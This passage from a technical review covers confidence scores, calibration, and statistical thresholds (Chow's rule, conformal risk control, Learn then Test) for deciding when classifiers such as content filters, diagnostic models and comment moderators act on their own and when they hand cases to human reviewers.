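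Agarwal and colleagues tested stated confidence on two models prompted without reasoning, Llama 70B and the largest Qwen3. The PRR was 0.00 and 0.01, so stated confidence was useless for deciding which answers to withhold. The models gave their codes and confidence in a single response, and asking for confidence separately might work better.

Another measure compares five answers per report from the same two models. It roughly counts the different answers, from 1 if all five lists of codes are identical to 5 if no two lists share a code. Its PRR was 0.57 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen3, slightly below the 0.60 and 0.54 of token entropy from a single answer. Multiplying the two scores raised the PRR to 0.61 and 0.57, a small gain for five extra answers.

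### Is it the architecture or the training?

Unlike the fine-tuned generative models in this test, the encoders read text in both directions and assign a probability to each label instead of writing the label as text. A model can have one of these two properties without the other. Agarwal and colleagues put a classification layer on Llama, and *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) lists masked language models, BERT's type, among its generative approaches to classification.

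| Model and size | PRR with a classification layer | PRR when writing the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Ettin, 1 billion | 0.46 (encoder) | 0.56 (generative version) |
| Ettin, 400 million | 0.44 (encoder) | 0.57 (generative version) |

The architecture is the same within each Llama pair, and the two larger models ranked their answers clearly better when they wrote the codes. The Ettin pairs, which Weller and colleagues trained with the same data and recipe, show a similar gap, but the models in each pair differ in both architecture and way of answering.

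Among models with a classification layer, architecture seems to matter little. The largest encoder had a PRR of 0.46, the same as Llama with 3 billion parameters. Agarwal and colleagues did not test the generative version of Ettin with a classification layer, which would be a cleaner comparison. The evidence so far suggests that the way a model learns to answer matters more than whether it reads in both directions. This is relevant to chatbot safety filters, many of which are generative models fine-tuned to write a verdict.

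Fine-tuning helped the smaller models most. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a PRR of 0.20 when prompted and 0.63 when fine-tuned to write the codes, while the 70-billion-parameter model had 0.60 and 0.55. The prompted versions had general instruction training and the fine-tuned ones did not, so fine-tuning on the reports is not the only difference between them.

These results come from one dataset, and Agarwal and colleagues trained each model only once. They report a PRR of 0.60 in the main results and 0.70 in the appendix for what appears to be the same fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama, a difference as large as the gap between the two 1-billion-parameter Ettin models. The training objective also matters. When they gave the largest encoder a separate classification layer for each level of codes, its PRR rose from 0.46 to 0.50, but its macro F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.48.

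A better ranking also doesn't guarantee better results. The 1-billion-parameter encoder had an average Jaccard score of 0.61, compared with 0.57 for its generative twin. Suppose a perfect ranking would add 0.2 to either score, averaged over every share of reports that could be withheld. The encoder gets 0.46 of that gain and the generative model 0.56. The encoder would then average 0.61 + 0.46 × 0.2 = 0.70, and the generative model 0.57 + 0.56 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the encoder would score higher even though it ranks its own answers less well.

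### Small encoders and small generative models

Stekel also ran the 209 decision tasks on two small generative models that had no training for the test format and chose among the options by letter. Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters) had an ECE of 22.9% and Gemma 3 (1 billion) had an ECE of 41.7%, both higher than any of the six trained encoders. The encoders' advantage was less clear on four text-classification datasets they had not seen in training, where their ECE ranged from 1.3% to 16.1% and Qwen3's was 8.4%.

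Shuffling the answer options changed 67% to 76% of the generative models' answers, compared with 12% to 23% of the encoders' answers. It changed only 2% of the answers from an older encoder that scores each option in a separate pass. If a model's answer depends on the order of the options, so does its confidence in that answer.

Stekel used plain prompts and did not correct for order, so the results understate what the two generative models can do. The comparison shows that training for the task format helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

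In another experiment, Stekel trained a 32-million-parameter encoder on each question about three times instead of once, with the same number of training steps. Its ECE fell from 10.2% to 4.0% on a benchmark suite related to the training data. On outside tasks, its accuracy was almost unchanged, but its Brier score worsened from 0.602 to 0.672, which Stekel thinks is likely due to overconfidence from the repetition. A developer who checked only the related benchmarks would have chosen the version with the worse Brier score on outside tasks.

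### Probes often fail on new subjects

Probes have a similar weakness. Braun and colleagues trained several kinds on the internal activity of three reasoning models with 27 to 31 billion parameters or somewhat fewer, using 256 labelled answers from one benchmark and another 256 to choose settings. They then tested each probe on new questions from that benchmark and on three others. The four benchmarks covered general knowledge, competition mathematics, graduate-level questions and trivia.

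Linear probes and small neural networks had average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.82 on the benchmark they were trained on, but only 0.60 to 0.69 on the others. Two of the networks, trained on one model's trivia answers, scored exactly 0.5 on all three other benchmarks. The simplest probe was the most stable, with an average AUROC that fell by only 0.01 to 0.04 on new benchmarks. It subtracts the average internal vector for right answers from the average for wrong ones, and scores a new answer by its position along the resulting direction.

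Eusebi and colleagues tested their probe only on the kind of questions it was trained on, so its gains over token probability may not carry over to other tasks. SUE may have the same limitation, since it learns from an encoder's mistakes in much the same way.

Braun and colleagues also propose a score that needs no labelled answers. They identify directions in the model's internal vectors that correspond to words of doubt, such as "ambiguous" and "unknown", and subtract the directions for words of certainty. They then measure how strongly the model's state at the end of its reasoning points toward doubt, and multiply this by the average token entropy. The score had an average AUROC of 0.71.

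Response length alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69, because wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning. That was slightly better than comparing ten sampled answers by meaning (0.68) and much better than asking the model whether its answer was true (0.57). Among responses of similar length, length was barely better than chance (0.52), while the new score still reached about 0.69.

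### A separate model as the judge

A separate model can also judge the answers. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a generative model to estimate the probability that another model's answer is right. It reads the question, any images and the answer, then calculates the probability from its own logits for two tokens, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". Because it doesn't need the other model's token probabilities, it works with commercial models that hide them.

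Hayes and colleagues trained it on 32,419 answers from seven models to questions from 20 benchmarks. On new questions answered by the same models, its AUROC was 0.862, compared with 0.610 for the models' own stated confidence. On thirteen models not used in training, including GPT-6 Astra, its average AUROC was 0.814.

This single judge did about equally well on questions with and without images, and its performance varied more between tasks than between text and images. Training on image questions also improved its judgments of text answers when difficult text examples were scarce. Strong models make few mistakes on many text benchmarks, so image questions supplied extra examples of wrong answers.

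The judge doesn't rely only on spotting difficult questions. Hayes and colleagues found that it still tended to rank right answers higher on 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. It also doesn't depend much on cautious wording. Removing words such as "maybe" changed the AUROC by less than 0.002, and adding them lowered it by about 0.02.

A judge trained only on answers from four strong models transferred poorly to eleven unseen models, with an average AUROC of 0.649. The average rose to 0.814 when Hayes and colleagues added answers from three weaker models to the training data. The judge was also given the names of the model and the benchmark, which may be missing in practice, since a customer's question doesn't come from a named benchmark. Without these names, its AUROC on the original test set fell from 0.863 to 0.813.

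Its ranking carries over to new models better than its calibration does. On four unseen open models, the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.83, but the ECE was 21% to 30%. Isotonic regression on 100 labelled answers per model lowered the ECE to 5–6%.

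## How does a confidence score become a decision?

Whether a system should act on an answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. If the probabilities are reliable, the harm alone determines the threshold for acting. But that threshold often lies where the probabilities are hardest to check, so an operator may also want a statistical guarantee on the error rate. Such guarantees are available, but they require many labelled cases and hold only as long as new cases resemble those.

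### Comparing the costs

Suppose a wrong automatic answer costs C_e and handing the case to a person costs C_r. If an answer is right with probability c, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − c) × C_e, while handing it over costs C_r. Acting is cheaper when

c > 1 − C_r / C_e

The system should act when its confidence is above 90% if a mistake costs as much as ten reviews, or above 99% if a mistake costs as much as 100. This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970).

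A content filter can let a harmful text through or block a harmless one, and these mistakes aren't equally serious. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to the first mistake, 5 to the second and 1 to human review. If p is the probability that a text is harmful, allowing it has an expected loss of 100p and blocking it has an expected loss of 5(1 − p). Allowing the text is better than review when 100p < 1, which means p is below 1%. Blocking it is better than review when 5(1 − p) < 1, which means p is above 80%. Texts between those thresholds should go to a person.

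| Probability of harm | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 4.98 | 1 | Allow |
| 2% | 2.00 | 4.90 | 1 | Review |
| 50% | 50.00 | 2.50 | 1 | Review |
| 90% | 90.00 | 0.50 | 1 | Block |

The calculation assumes that reviewers are always right. If they miss one harmful text in ten, review costs 1 + 10p. The lower threshold rises only from 1% to 1.1%, but the upper one drops from 80% to 27%, because a reviewer may now miss a text that is probably harmful.

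The rule depends only on which class is most likely and whether its probability is above or below the threshold, as Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. The filter can estimate 99% when the true probability is 85% and still correctly block the text. An error that moves the estimate across the threshold changes the decision, however. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

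A model can also learn when to defer a decision. In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, Chandrasekaran (2026) trained a BERT model to answer "yes", "no" or "to be decided", and it chose correctly in 83% of test cases. This method requires training examples of cases that need further review. Thresholds are still needed because the training labels don't include an operator's costs.

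### Telling 0.5% from 2%

Most texts that reach a filter are harmless, so most decisions fall near the lower threshold. The filter has to distinguish a text with a 0.5% chance of being harmful, which it should allow, from one with a 2% chance, which it should send to review. These correspond to 99.5% and 98% confidence in the label "harmless", so both fall into the top bin when expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated with ten bins.

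Suppose a filter gets this distinction backwards on a million texts. It gives a 0.5% chance of harm to the half whose true chance is 2%, and a 2% chance to the half whose true chance is 0.5%. Average confidence and accuracy are both 98.75%, so the ECE is zero if all the texts fall in one bin. Yet the filter allows the riskier half, which includes 10,000 harmful texts, and sends the safer half to review. That costs 1.5 million, compared with 750,000 if the filter had scored both groups correctly. Bins narrow enough to separate the groups would give an ECE of 1.5%, which would still look good for a BERT model.

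Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested such thresholds on encoder models that choose among options supplied with each request. In this test, the options were five possible meanings of a request to a digital assistant. They counted each mistake as equal to 100 reviews, which puts Chow's threshold at 99%. For a model built on ModernBERT, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 5.9% to 4.7% but raised the average loss per request from 0.83 reviews to 1.01. Sending every request to a person would have given a loss of exactly 1. The increase comes from five accepted mistakes instead of one among 1,000 requests, so it may be due to chance.

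For a multilingual model on Portuguese requests, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 11% to 4.5% and the cost from 3.04 to 1.28, which was still higher than the cost of reviewing every request. Calibration was much worse on requests about dates and times, where the ECE was 31% even after scaling. ECE tends to come out too high in small groups, but hardly by that much.

Rounding can make a strict threshold impossible to set. Brom and Weigang also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities rounded to two decimals and whose design is not public. Jev answered 728 Portuguese requests with a probability of 1.00, and four of those answers were wrong. An operator who wants to act only when the probability is above 99.9% can't set that threshold, because Jev returns no values between 0.99 and 1.00.

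### Setting the threshold on held-out cases

The harm from errors and the burden of handling rejected cases are often hard to put into numbers. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative that fixes the highest acceptable error rate and automates as many cases as possible without exceeding it. The scores must rank cases well by how likely they are to be correct, but they don't have to be calibrated. A developer sorts labelled held-out cases by confidence and chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted cases within the limit.

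This simple method fails about half the time. It sets the threshold where the observed error rate reaches the target, so the true rate is as likely to be above the target as below it. Brom and Weigang treated 2,000 requests as the whole population, repeatedly drew 1,000 of them for calibration, and checked each resulting threshold against the full set. When the target was strict enough to matter, 39% to 53% of the thresholds missed it. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) attributes the harm to people reading the target as a guarantee, which the method does not provide.

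### Conformal risk control

A small correction turns the held-out error rate into a guarantee. The method is called conformal risk control and comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. For the filter's lower threshold it could work like this:

1. Give each text a loss of 1 if it is harmful and the filter allows it, and 0 otherwise.
2. Choose a target α for the average loss, such as 0.5% of all texts.
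3. Label n texts that played no part in training, and compute the average loss R(t) on them for each threshold t.
4. Use the most permissive threshold for which [n × R(t) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 2,000 labelled texts, the fourth step requires (misses + 1) / 2,001 ≤ 0.005, so the filter may miss nine harmful texts. Without the added 1, it could miss ten. The 1 counts the next text as a miss because its label is unknown. If that text is equally likely to be any of the 2,001, its chance of being harmful and getting through is at most 0.5%. This condition, called exchangeability, means that the order of the cases carries no information, so a new case is no different in kind from the labelled ones.

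*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so a single set can still produce a bad threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit the average share of tumor pixels missed by an image model to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, the model missed an average of 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Many splits therefore probably ended above 10%, although some of that spread comes from the limited size of the test set.

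The loss must also never rise when the filter gets stricter. The share of all texts that are both harmful and allowed meets this condition, but the share of allowed texts that are harmful does not. Suppose a filter allows 1,000 texts, five of them harmful. A stricter threshold might remove 500 harmless texts and none of the harmful ones, which doubles the rate from 0.5% to 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with losses that can rise, the method can miss its target by almost any amount. One fix is to assign each text its highest loss at any stricter threshold. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, roughly that one more case hardly changes the chosen threshold, and uses this to extend the guarantee to other losses. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) addresses the related problem that accepting only some cases can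 itself break exchangeability.

### Learn then Test

For the error rate among accepted cases, an earlier method by largely the same group is a better fit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test:

1. List the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, from strictest to most permissive.
2. For each threshold, assume that the true error rate among accepted cases is above the target α. Compute how likely it would be, at an error rate of exactly α, to see as few errors as the calibration data shows. This is the p-value.
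3. Start with the strictest threshold and move down as long as the p-value is at most δ, for example 5%.
4. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

With δ = 5%, the chance that a calibration set leads to an unsafe threshold, one that does not meet the guarantee, is at most one in twenty. Testing many thresholds normally requires a stricter significance level for each test, because each extra test is another chance for an unsafe threshold to pass by luck. The fixed order makes this unnecessary, because the procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the strictest unsafe one passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

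An invented example with a target of 5% errors shows how this differs from the simple method:

| Confidence threshold | Accepted cases | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.037 | Pass |
| 0.95 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 0.026 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 300 | 10 | 3.3% | 0.112 | Stop |
| 0.80 | 450 | 22 | 4.9% | – | Not tested |

Learn then Test sets the threshold at 0.95 and accepts 200 cases. The simple method would set it at 0.80 and accept 450, because the observed error rate there is still just under 5%.

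The guarantee reduces how much can be automated, by an amount that depends on the model. The table shows Brom and Weigang's results with 1,000 calibration requests. The multilingual encoder is built on mmBERT, a multilingual relative of ModernBERT. They had fine-tuned this encoder on the task, whereas the ModernBERT model had no training on it.

| Model and promised accuracy | Broken promises, simple method | Broken promises, Learn then Test | Decided per 1,000, simple method | Decided per 1,000, Learn then Test |
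|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned multilingual encoder, 99% | 41% | 2% | 953 | 851 |
| ModernBERT without fine-tuning, 95% | 50% | 2% | 831 | 471 |
| ModernBERT without fine-tuning, 99% | 53% | 1% | 503 | 56 |

At 99%, the fine-tuned encoder keeps most of its automation, while the other model loses nearly all of it. In 147 of 190 such evaluations, the simple method violated its guarantee more often than the permitted 5%, while Learn then Test did so in none. These evaluations drew their calibration cases from the same 2,000 requests that served as the population. On requests from outside that set, Learn then Test met its guarantee in four of six cases.

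A certified error rate is an average over everything the system accepts, so it does not replace the cost calculation. Suppose the filter allows 95,000 texts with a 0.1% chance of being harmful and 5,000 with a 3% chance. The average is about 0.25%, well within a limit of 1%. Reviewing the 5,000 riskier texts would still be worthwhile, because it would cost 5,000 and catch about 150 harmful texts that would otherwise cost 15,000 in total.

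Some accuracy targets can't be met at any threshold. Brom and Weigang prove that accuracy among accepted cases can't exceed a limit set by the inputs. If every comment were as disputed as the earlier one that 70 of 100 annotators called toxic, accuracy couldn't exceed 70%, whichever cases were accepted. Only more information about each case, or a coarser question, would raise that limit.

### How many labelled cases it takes

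Strict guarantees need a lot of data even when the model makes no mistakes. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing n accepted cases without an error is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of r at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Certifying an error rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 accepted cases without an error.

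| Error rate to certify | Accepted cases needed with no errors | With one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Only accepted cases count, so a system that hands over half of its cases needs twice as many labels. A small team with 500 labelled texts can't certify an error rate below about 0.6%, however good the model is.

### Certifying every group

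An operator may want a guarantee for each kind of request or each group of users, since a good average can hide a bad result for one of them. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study how often the available labels can produce such guarantees at all. They prove a formula for the chance that a threshold with n accepted cases and a true error rate of r will pass the test:

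chance of passing = P(at most e* errors in n cases, at error rate r)

Here e* is the largest number of errors with which the test still passes. For a target error rate of 10%, a test at the 5% level and 179 accepted cases, e* is 11. A model with a true error rate of 5% has about an 81% chance of making 11 errors or fewer and so being certified.

Guaranteeing many groups at once requires a stricter test for each. Priye and colleagues divide the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among the groups. For an 80% chance of passing, each group then needs this many accepted cases:

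| Groups | True error rate | Cases needed per group (target: 10% errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

The number of labelled cases needed depends much less on the number of groups than on how far the model's true error rate is from the target. Fifty groups require 22,500 labelled cases at 450 per group, but about 670,000 if the error rate is 9%.

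Merging groups is one way to save labels. Priye and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa and DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, on three collections of requests to banks and digital assistants, including CLINC. Their planning method uses some labelled data to propose ways of merging the groups and other data to choose among them. It put a larger share of requests under a certificate than merging groups into units with similar amounts of data did in 59 of 60 comparisons. The average gain ranged from 0.5 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Its advantage over random merging was much smaller and sometimes negative. The method also needs a score that ranks mistakes well. In simulations, it gained 11 points of coverage with a strong score and less than one with a weak score.

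The drawback of merging is that a certificate for a merged group guarantees nothing about the smaller groups within it. In one collection, where the requests belonged to 18 named scenarios, coverage fell by 17 to 25 points when Priye and colleagues allowed merging only within a scenario. Even with the best planning method, on average fewer than six of the 18 scenarios had any certified requests. For the others, the system would have to hand every request to a person or act without a guarantee.

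They also certified a comment moderator, but it was a simple word-based classifier, not an encoder. With a target of at most 10% unjustified blocks, it could act on 97% of the comments it considered toxic under one overall guarantee, and on 85% with separate guarantees for five types of toxicity. However, a wrong block is the less serious mistake in the cost example. The certificates don't cover toxic comments that the classifier let through, and certifying those would require a far stricter target.

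Useful guarantees are even harder to obtain for rare classes. If one text in 1,000 is harmful, a guarantee that at most 0.1% of all texts are harmful and get through is worthless, because a filter that allows everything would meet it. A useful guarantee would limit the share of harmful texts that the filter misses. Certifying that this share is at most 1% takes at least 299 harmful texts, all caught, and finding that many in a random sample means labelling about 299,000 texts. Searching for harmful texts with keywords requires less labelling, but the sample then no longer resembles the filter's real traffic, so the guarantee no longer holds.

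### When the cases change

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. In Priye and colleagues' version of CLINC, about 6% of the calibration requests were for services the assistant didn't offer. When they raised the share of such requests to 30%, the precision of a gate with a 90% target fell to 75%. The fix depends on how the new cases differ from the calibration cases.

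If only the mix of cases changes, developers can reweight the calibration data so that a type of request that has become five times as common counts five times as much. With exact weights, precision rose to 94%, but the system could answer only 46% of requests. With estimated weights, it answered 69% of requests with 87% precision, so it still missed the target.

Reweighting can't help if the same kind of text now has a different correct answer, as when a harmless phrase becomes a code word for drugs. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some confident correct answers into errors. At a severity of 5%, new labels restored precision to 91%, but coverage fell to 52%. At 10%, no threshold passed. Monitoring detected a shift of 2.5% within 2,000 checks only 11% of the time.

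Brom and Weigang found that ordinary differences between users can invalidate an accuracy guarantee. They set a threshold for Jev on English requests to guarantee 95% accuracy, then applied it to the same kinds of requests in 51 other language versions, and the guarantee held in eight of them. Typing errors also caused guarantees that had held on clean text to fail, although training an encoder on text with such errors made it more accurate on that text without reducing its accuracy on clean text. When they simulated a gradual decline in accuracy, resetting the threshold on new labels in each period kept the guarantee most often. To maintain such a guarantee, the operator therefore needs a steady supply of labelled cases from current traffic, including some that the system accepted on its own, because the guarantee covers those cases.

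## Does handing uncertain cases to people reduce errors?

In simulations, handing a model's least certain cases to a person removes many of its errors, on both text and images. The benefit can shrink when the data comes from a new source, and it depends on how good the reviewers are. The simulations use a dataset's own labels in place of a reviewer, so the simulated person is never wrong. Real moderators disagree often enough to cancel part of the gain.

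### Fallback systems for image classifiers

Researchers have tested handovers for longer with images than with other kinds of data. A self-driving car has no time to ask a person, so when its model is uncertain, the car can switch to a separate, verified safety system. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (2020), Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues proposed two measures for systems that hand over uncertain cases. The remaining error rate is the share of all cases that the system answers confidently but wrongly, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share it answers confidently and correctly. The system hands over all other cases.

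On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a strict threshold lowered the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2%, and the remaining accuracy rate to 75%. Out of 100 pictures, the system would therefore keep 77, with 75 classified correctly and 2 incorrectly. It would hand over the other 23, of which it had got about 10 wrong and 13 right. The error rate among the pictures it kept would be 2.6%.

Ensembles of seven networks offered the best trade-off on all three image collections. Softmax confidence did surprisingly well on German traffic signs but could not reduce the error rate as far as the other methods, presumably because some misread signs had a confidence above every threshold Henne and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10, softmax confidence was much less useful for removing errors in a large network than in a small six-layer one.

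### Eye scans from two countries

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, and doctors screen for it with photographs of the eye. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained a network to detect it and measured uncertainty by how much the network's answer varied across repeated runs with dropout. Referring the least certain 20% of 53,576 photographs to a doctor raised accuracy on the rest from about 87% to at least 90%.

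They also looked for moderate or worse disease, the level at which a patient should see a specialist. The AUROC, here the chance that an eye with the disease scores higher than one without it, was 0.927 with no referral. It rose to 0.938, 0.947 and 0.956 when they referred 10%, 20% and 30% of the photographs. By contrast, when they looked for mild disease and used ordinary softmax to choose which photographs to refer, referring up to 30% gave a lower AUROC than referring the same number at random.

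In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) used twelve methods to train networks on retinal photographs from the United States. They then tested referral on other US photographs and on 2,929 from India, taken with different equipment. The table shows accuracy before and after referring the least certain half of the photographs, and the share of all errors found in that half. Referring half at random would catch 50% of the errors.

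| Method | US, accuracy | US, errors caught | India, accuracy | India, errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single plain network | 88.6% → 95.9% | 82% | 86.2% → 87.6% | 55% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% → 97.4% | 86% | 86.8% → 88.1% | 55% |
| Ensemble of three plain networks | 90.3% → 97.2% | 86% | 87.5% → 92.4% | 70% |
| Ensemble of three networks with random weights | 87.8% → 95.4% | 81% | 87.0% → 93.7% | 76% |

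Even the plain network's softmax output catches most of the errors on US photographs, but both softmax and dropout are barely better than choosing cases at random on Indian ones. The networks in the last row, which draw each weight from a learned distribution, are slightly worse than the others on US photographs but the best of the four on Indian ones. A clinic that chose its method using US data would probably not have picked them.

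The AUROC for disease before referral, the usual test of a diagnostic model, did not indicate that the AUROC would fall once uncertain cases were referred. It was higher on Indian photographs than on US ones (0.940 against 0.914 for dropout). After dropout referred the least certain half of the Indian photographs, the AUROC on the rest fell to 0.874, and at 70% referral it fell to 0.653. At 50% referral, the AUROC fell for nine of the twelve methods, although accuracy rose for all twelve.

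Accuracy and AUROC can diverge like this if most of the kept cases are healthy. Suppose a model keeps 100 patients, 90 of them healthy, and classifies all 100 as healthy with high confidence. It is 90% accurate but misses all ten patients with the disease, and no doctor would see them because only low-confidence cases are referred.

Referral worked better when the new photographs differed only in severity. Band and colleagues trained models on eyes with no more than moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. Accuracy rose steadily as the models referred more cases, and the model using dropout reached 100% accuracy once it had referred about half of them. Many signs of severe disease are stronger versions of moderate ones, so the cues the models had learned were still useful for classifying severe cases correctly.

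### Skin lesions

Asgharnezhad, Tabarisaadi and colleagues (2025) counted every kind of outcome in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Automated Skin Cancer Classification*. They sorted photographs of skin lesions into seven types, using a large pre-trained vision transformer with small classifiers on top. Each photograph counted as certain or uncertain depending on the entropy of the averaged prediction. These are average counts over ten runs with 2,003 test photographs:

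| Method | Wrong, flagged | Wrong, not flagged | Right, flagged | Right, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of six | 268 | 49 | 381 | 1,305 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 283 | 27 | 533 | 1,160 |

The ensemble flagged 649 photographs, 32% of the total, and had misclassified 41% of them. A dermatologist who corrected all of these errors would raise accuracy from 84.2% to 97.6%. Dropout missed 22 fewer errors but flagged 167 more photographs. This doesn't show that dropout ranks errors better, since a stricter threshold for the ensemble would also have caught more errors.

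No dermatologist reviewed the flagged photographs. The counts also weight all errors equally, although mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole is far more serious than confusing two harmless lesions.

### Medical text

In *Domain-specific or Uncertainty-aware models*, Sinha, Mickus and colleagues (2024) compared two ways to improve an encoder's confidence scores on medical text. One is to start from a model pre-trained on that kind of text, such as BioBERT. The other is DropConnect, which resembles dropout but switches off random weights instead of whole units. They used DropConnect only in the final layer and averaged three passes.

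They trained each version ten times on three English and three French tasks. The table gives the AUROC for errors, with entropy as the score:

| Task | General model | Medical model | General model, DropConnect | Medical model, DropConnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English abstracts: patient's condition | 0.625 | 0.648 | 0.624 | 0.673 |
| English medical statements: does one follow from the other? | 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.740 | 0.770 |
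| English discharge records: smoking | 0.758 | 0.716 | 0.742 | 0.748 |
| French spoken requests: prescriptions | 0.654 | 0.872 | 0.651 | 0.858 |
| French exam questions: number of right answers | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.682 |
| French abstracts: medical specialty | 0.656 | 0.661 | 0.650 | 0.648 |

On five of the six tasks, the four versions' values are within 0.05 of one another. The values vary more between tasks, from 0.625 to 0.758 for the general model alone. Using eight other measures of accuracy and uncertainty, Sinha and colleagues also found that the task mattered much more than either medical pre-training or DropConnect.

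Medical pre-training seems to help a lot with French prescriptions, but the evidence is weak. About 92% of the training examples have the same label. The accuracy of the medical model without DropConnect also had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points between runs, so at least one run must have performed very badly. The comparison isn't a strong test of uncertainty methods in general either, because it randomized only the last layer, and other studies also found little benefit from dropout there.

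None of these tests handed cases to people, though the benchmark of medical-device reports came closer by withholding uncertain answers. An AUROC of 0.65 suggests that referral would waste much of a doctor's time, since a right answer would look less certain than a wrong one about a third of the time. *From Uncertainty to Trust* (Azam, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) presents a form of dropout meant to let clinicians check only the low-confidence predictions, but its three datasets held between 100 and 2,330 texts. Even the largest is too small to certify an error rate of 0.1%.

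### Comment moderation

The main test of handing uncertain text classifications to people is *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, in which Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues combined BERT with a simulated moderator. The moderator can review only a fixed share of the comments and labels all of those correctly, while BERT classifies the rest.

They call the share of reviewed comments that the model had got wrong the review efficiency. It determines how much the moderator adds:

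joint accuracy = model accuracy + review share × review efficiency

Reviewing a comment improves accuracy only if the model labelled it wrongly. Suppose a model is right on 95% of comments, people review 5% of all comments, and the model mislabelled 40% of the ones they review. The review corrects 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of all comments, which raises joint accuracy to 97%. If people reviewed a random 5% instead, the model would have mislabelled only 5% of those, and joint accuracy would be 95.25%.

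Review efficiency can't stay high as the review share grows. The model in this example misclassifies 5% of comments, so when people review 10%, it can have misclassified at most half of the comments they see. The formula also applies to the skin lesions, where 84.2% + 0.324 × 41.3% gives the same 97.6% as before.

Kivlichan and colleagues trained BERT on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, 9.6% of them toxic. They tested it on other Wikipedia comments and on about a million reader comments from some 50 news sites, where only about 2.5% were toxic. The news comments are a realistic test of a model in use because they cover other topics and contain more new words and deliberate misspellings.

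They compared plain BERT with Monte Carlo dropout, SNGP, an ensemble of ten BERT models and an ensemble of ten SNGP models. The table shows how well each separated toxic from harmless comments, and how well its uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones:

| Method | AUROC for toxicity, Wikipedia | AUROC for toxicity, news | AUROC for errors, Wikipedia | AUROC for errors, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
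| Plain BERT | 0.973 | 0.780 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.973 | 0.781 | 0.928 | 0.950 |
| SNGP | 0.974 | 0.770 | 0.924 | 0.946 |
| Ensemble | 0.974 | 0.785 | 0.925 | 0.942 |
| SNGP ensemble | 0.974 | 0.775 | 0.925 | 0.946 |

BERT was much worse at recognizing toxic comments on the news sites, but its uncertainty was still a good guide to which comments it had misclassified. The five methods' scores for ranking errors differed by less than 0.01, far less than their scores for detecting unfamiliar requests to a digital assistant.

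Plain BERT's accuracy rose from 92.3% on Wikipedia to 96.3% on news, but only because toxic comments are rarer in news. A filter that called every news comment harmless would be correct about 97.5% of the time. Accuracy is a poor measure of a moderation system, so Kivlichan and colleagues preferred a joint AUROC. It measures how well the system separates toxic from harmless comments across all removal thresholds, with the moderator correcting the same reviewed comments at each threshold.

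### Uncertain comments or toxic-looking ones?

Many moderation systems send human reviewers the comments with the highest toxicity scores. The alternative is to send the most uncertain ones, ranked by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that a comment is toxic. A comment with p = 0.95 ranks near the top by toxicity, but its uncertainty is only 0.0475. A comment with p = 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.21, so reviewers would see it well before the first comment if the list were ranked by uncertainty.

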